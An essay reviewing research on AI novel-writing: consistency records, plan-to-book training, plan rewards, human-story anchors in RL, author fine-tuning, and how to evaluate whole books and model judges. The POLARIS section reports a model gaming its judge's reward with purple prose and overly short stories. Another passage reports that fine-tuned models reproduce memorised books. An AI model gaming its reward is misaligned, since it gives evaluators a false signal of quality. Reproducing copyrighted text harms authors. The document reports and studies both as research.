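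The outline for chapter 6 includes only that she reports her brother to the police. Without the details of chapter 5, a model could easily have her hand over the letter. The record shows that she no longer has it, so the model can either send her to the police without proof or revise chapter 5 so that she keeps the letter. Sending her without proof also gives the burning a consequence. A running summary might have dropped the letter as a minor detail before it mattered to the plot.

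NSTAgent has no separate program that compares a draft with the record, so the writing model has to detect conflicts itself. It seldom corrected text it had already written (0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average), which suggests that the record mostly prevents contradictions.

### Counting contradictions in a long book

Wan and Chen had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, list the contradictions in each story and quote the conflicting passages. If it finds E contradictions in W words, the error density is

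E / (W/10,000)

This figure is misleading for whole novels, because a judge that reads 100,000 words doesn't list every contradiction it could. In stories by an earlier version of the system, the judge reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The density fell by half, although nothing suggests that the longer books were more consistent. Wan and Chen therefore have the judge read the whole text but report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages is in a fixed window of roughly the last 10,000 words. The burned letter would count if it turned up again in the final chapter. Eight such errors in a window of 10,400 words give a density of 7.7 per 10,000 words.

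The table compares the record with a running summary, using the same outlines for both.

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At 100,000 words, the record reduced the density by 39% for DeepSeek and 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna. At 10,000 words it made no real difference for Luna, presumably because a strong model can fit everything important into a summary of a short story. Both the record and the lookup tools helped. At 20,000 words, DeepSeek's density was 8.4 with both, 9.4 without the record and 9.8 without the tools. Removing the record mainly caused timeline errors and abandoned plot threads, while removing the tools caused more mistakes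 in factual details.

A density of 7.2 is still high. At that rate, the judge would report about 70 contradictions in a 100,000-word novel, though some would be false alarms. No people rated the books, and the judge comes from the same family as one of the writing models.

A list of promises to keep could also make a model's stories too tidy. StoryScope found that machine-written stories already tend this way, and a model that works through its list may resolve plot threads that a novelist would leave open. The 100,000-word books ended with about nine open requirements on average, but the count doesn't show whether these were left open deliberately or by oversight.

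### From a plan to a human-written book

A record of events won't stop a narrator from explaining the theme. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) attribute this habit to assistant training, which rewards directness and honesty, whereas fiction needs liars, unreliable narrators and unresolved questions. They work for Pageshift Entertainment, which built the model they describe.

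The method takes human-written books apart and trains a model to put them back together. Language models carried out four steps for about 6,000 public-domain books.

1. They divided each chapter into scenes and scored each scene for qualities such as action, dialogue, exposition and pacing.
2. They summarised the scenes, then used these summaries to describe each chapter's events, characters and style.
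3. They combined the chapter descriptions into a plan of the whole book, with its story arcs, world rules and the roles of its characters.
4. They wrote a request that a user might have made for such a book.

Training runs in the opposite direction, so the model is given the request and learns to predict the plan and then the original text, using ordinary next-token prediction. Zierstek and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter base model so that it would have fewer assistant habits to unlearn. A model trained this way on a spy novel would learn to produce the human author's chapter about a betrayal, with the same things left unexplained.

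They compared the new model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on first chapters written for 360 requests. A language model extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules decided whether the chapter passed each of seven tests. The new model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude on four. Claude did better at keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the point of view. The new model passed the test for keeping a mystery unresolved 32.2% of the time, while the other two each passed it less than 8% of the time.

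These results fit the theory that assistant training makes models resolve things too soon, but they don't prove it, because the new model differs from its rivals in starting point, size and training data. The researchers also chose the seven tests themselves, and nobody asked readers whether they enjoyed the chapters. An ending that resolves nothing could pass the mystery test and still annoy readers.

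The model also follows its plans less closely in later chapters. On a 1-to-7 scale for how well a chapter follows its plan, the average fell from about 5.4 for chapter 1 to about 4.0 for the last chapter the researchers evaluated. They consider this insufficient for reliable book-length writing. A record like NSTAgent's might help, since it would give the model information about what happened in the earlier chapters and not just what was planned, but no published test has combined the two methods.

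### Rewarding plans that predict the next chapter

A story can follow its plan faithfully and still have a dull plot, so Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, tried to improve the planning. They gave a model a sketch of a novel, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The model then wrote a detailed plan for that chapter. Its reward depended on how much the plan helped a frozen copy of the model predict the chapter the human author wrote.

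Let x be the information about the story, a the plan and y the real next chapter. PPL is perplexity, the measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The improvement from the plan, in per cent, is

I = 100 × [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)]

Suppose the real chapter has a perplexity of 20 without the plan, meaning the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. If the plan lowers the perplexity to 18, the improvement is 100 × (1 − 18/20), or 10%. A plan for chapter 5 that contains only "she chairs a cabinet meeting" would add little to the synopsis. A plan in which she studies each minister's face, wondering who bought the secrets, would earn a high reward if the real chapter contained something similar.

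The gains in the experiment were much smaller than 10%, ranging after training from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction. A gain of 1.7% would lower a perplexity of 20 only to about 19.7. Gurung and Lapata therefore rewarded small improvements. A plan received no reward for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for 0.05% to just under 1%, 0.9 for 1% to just under 2%, and the full reward of 1 for 2% or more. They used 30 novels published in or after 2024 because the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

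People who worked in creative writing compared the resulting chapters. Overall, the estimated chance that they would prefer a chapter with a trained plan was 76.5% against one written without a plan and 64.7% against one with an untrained plan. Compared with no plan, the trained plan scored 81.2% for creativity and 80.0% for language, but only 52.9% for plot, which is close to even and odd for a method meant to improve plot reasoning. Each comparison had only 20 judgments, so the differences between categories may be noise.

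The reward is also limited because it treats one author's chapter as the right answer. An excellent plan for a different chapter could score zero, and a plan could score well by guessing names and vocabulary without improving the plot. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between improvement in perplexity and human preference was 0.33, so the reward only loosely tracks what readers like. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the human author's chapter to any machine-written one.

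### Human stories as anchors

Reinforcement learning compares a model's answers with one another, which becomes a problem when the model writes five similar stories for the same prompt. It can learn which one is slightly better, but none of them shows it what a much better story would look like. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, therefore added a human-written story to each group. Let μ be the average reward of the model's own stories, σ their standard deviation and r* the reward of the human story. The advantage of the human story is

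A* = α · (r* − μ)/σ

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. Suppose the model's five stories have an average reward of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the best one scores 0.55. That story has an advantage of 1.25. A human story that scores 0.62 would have an advantage of 3, or 1.2 after multiplying by an α of 0.4. Training would then push the model towards the human story about as strongly as towards its own best story.

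Gemini 3 Flash scored the stories on six strengths, such as character depth and voice, and on ten faults, such as over-explanation and predictability. The model being trained learned to exploit early versions of this reward. When the researchers rewarded mainly the strengths, it wrote purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. Very short stories also scored too well because they had fewer sentences for the judge to criticise.

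The method used 1,388 human-written stories and just under $500 of computing and judging to make a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model write noticeably better. In a blind test, people clearly preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's and found them about as good as those of a Qwen model three times its size. Their comments mentioned atmosphere, voice and scenes that felt real. No training story was longer than 4,000 words, but the quality largely held up in stories of up to 12,000. That is encouraging, although 12,000 words is only about an eighth of a typical novel.

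### Fine-tuning on an author's books

The best evidence on prose comes from the blind test of 450-word passages in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each excerpt, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original text. This resembles plan-to-book training on a much smaller scale.

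The study reports its results as odds ratios, which can make differences seem larger than they are. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning means that experts chose the AI passage 74% of the time. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
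|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |

After fine-tuning, the share of AI passages that detectors flagged fell from 97% to 3% for Pangram and from 91% to zero for GPTZero. This may be partly because fine-tuning removed clichés, which expert readers had held against the prompted passages.

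The researchers checked whether the fine-tuned models were copying, and found little overlap between the generated passages and the authors' originals. Later work makes copying a more serious worry. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning on books can make a model reproduce text it memorised in pretraining, including books by authors who were not in the fine-tuning data. In the worst cases, the models reproduced 85% to 90% of a book across many attempts, with single copied passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Fine-tuning on artificial stories had far less effect, which suggests that the copied text was already stored in the model.

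These coverage figures combine 100 attempts at every excerpt, and most of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words, so an ordinary draft would contain much less copying. The finding also doesn't show that the passages in the blind test were copied. But it does mean that comparing a draft only with the books used for fine-tuning isn't enough, because the model may have copied from another author's novel.

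### Evaluating a whole book

None of these experiments asked people to finish a novel and say what they thought of it.

| Method | Longest text in the quality tests | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Story record | About 100,000 words | A language model |
| Plan-to-book training | A first chapter | A language model with fixed rules |
| Next-chapter reward | One chapter, about 1,500 words | Creative writers |
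| Human-story anchors | About 12,000 words | Language models, plus a blind test with people |
| Fine-tuning on an author | 450 words | 28 experts and 516 general readers |

A developer who wants to know whether a new system writes better novels could give the old and new systems the same 20 premises and have each system write a novel from each premise. The developer could compare the results with published novels that the readers haven't seen, which should include ordinary genre fiction as well as prize winners. The books then need four kinds of test.

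**Testers should check consistency in several places.** Wan and Chen's window covers the end of a book, but a reader may give up long before then. A tester can put windows near the beginning, middle and end, and also plant contradictions to see how many the judge finds. If it finds 16 out of 20, it misses about a fifth of such errors. Planting errors is useful because a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its instructions. In one of Wan and Chen's checks, leaving out a marker showing the judge which chapters to examine cut the share of confirmed errors it found from about 91% to 38%. As with claim-by-claim checking of factual text, people should also read a sample of the judge's reports, because it may mistake a character's lie for an inconsistency.

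**Readers in a blind test should be free to stop, and the test should record where they do.** Where readers give up is one of the most useful results, and paying them only if they finish would hide it. Ratings from finishers alone can mislead. Suppose 30 people start each of two novels. Twenty-four finish book A and give it an average of 6.4 out of 10, while only 12 finish book B and give it 7.1. Book B seems better, but if everyone who quit would have given their book a 4, the averages across all 30 readers would be 5.9 for A and 5.2 for B. Readers who finish can also be asked what a particular chapter changed. If most of them can't remember why the prime minister burned the letter, for example, that event probably didn't matter much.

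**Testers should compare the plots, endings and characters of all 20 books**, because models tend to reuse plots. They should also ask for several books from the same premise. People find such comparisons harder than judging quality, so each comparison needs several raters. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that human raters agreed substantially more on quality than on diversity in a validation study of 100 samples.

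Evaluators should check a model's novel for passages copied from other books by searching a large library, ignoring phrases that were already in the prompt. The length of the longest shared passage is more informative than an average overlap score, because a copied passage of 200 words is only 0.2% of a 100,000-word novel and barely changes the average. The search won't find a plot taken from another book and retold in new words, so someone who knows the genre has to look for that.

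A developer should report these results separately. In a single score, a lack of contradictions could make up for dullness, and a dull book is easy to keep consistent.

Readers are the main expense. A 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours to read at 250 words per minute, so having ten people read each of the 40 machine-written novels would take about 2,700 hours. That would cost about $40,000 at $15 an hour, the rate paid to general readers in the blind passage test. Experts charge far more. Ten readers for each of 40 books is also a better use of the money than 200 readers for each of two books, because one novel may succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the system that wrote it.

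### Can a model judge fiction?

Because reading is so expensive, most of these methods rely on model judges. Whether that is reasonable depends on what they are judging. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) finds that model ratings agree well with human ones when ranking story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately on individual stories. Much of the difference comes from averaging, which shrinks random errors in the ratings by a factor of ten over 100 stories, while a single story's score keeps its full error.

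*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no relationship between a model's ratings of surprise and human ratings for stories written by people. The rank correlation was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order. This is a serious weakness in a judge of plots, because a twist needs to surprise readers to work.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the preferred story out of four. GPT-4o did best of the existing models, with an accuracy of 66.3%. Four of the eight specialised reward models, which developers use to score answers in training, did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Xia and colleagues then trained their own model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it reached 75.0%. These figures may be too high, because other language models had usually chosen the preferred story before people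 verified the choice.

Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones. Averaging doesn't remove this kind of bias. In one *POLARIS* ranking, a model judge placed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human authors. That could be a fair judgement of those stories, but a biased judge would produce a similar ranking. The experts who read prompted passages would also be unlikely to agree with it.

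For training, a consistent bias is worse than random error. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of stories, so they mostly just slow learning. A bias pushes the model in the same direction every time, as the purple prose in the *POLARIS* experiments showed. It may help to have the judge reason before scoring. In one method the survey describes, the judge first maps the causes and effects in a story, which improved its correlation with human ratings by 3.6% to 16.6%. Even a larger gain would not show whether the model's taste or the reader's had changed, so developers need fresh human ratings throughout training.

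Human judges are an imperfect standard too. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with a kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. In the survey's main example, experts who assessed the creativity of stories had a kappa of 0.41. In the blind test of prompted passages, experts judging quality also had a kappa of 0.41, but general readers had a kappa of only 0.08, so there was hardly any shared opinion among them for a model to learn. A judge trained on their average preference could lead a model to write books that few people dislike but nobody loves. It would make more sense to train or test separate judges for different kinds of reader, such as people who like their mysteries solved and people who don't.

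### Whether imitation supplies what readers miss

Imitating human books seems to improve prose the most. Expert readers changed their minds about machine-written passages after the models were fine-tuned, and the comments on the *POLARIS* stories also support this. Imitation may also teach a model to withhold information, as the results on unresolved mysteries suggest, but we don't yet know whether readers notice the difference.

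Training on human novels does much less for consistency. A model can learn from them what a consistent story looks like, but not whether the letter in its own chapter 5 still exists. The plan-to-book model learned from thousands of complete novels and still drifted from its plans, while NSTAgent reduced contradictions without learning from any.

Finished books also don't contain the author's reasons for writing them that way. A novelist may have cut three versions of the cabinet scene because they made the prime minister too sympathetic. A model can learn to produce chapters like the published one, but the plans in these experiments are summaries that other models wrote afterwards. They describe what happens in a scene and sometimes its function, but they can't record the versions that the author rejected. Drafts, editors' letters and authors' notes might be better material for teaching models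 the reasons behind these choices, if writers were willing to share them.

Imitation might still produce a book with a purpose, and a story record makes it easier to test for one. A tester could save the record after chapter 4, make a second version with the betrayal deleted from the chapter, the outline and the record, and have the system write the rest of the novel several times from each version. The betrayal influenced the story only if the two sets of books differ more than books from the same version do.
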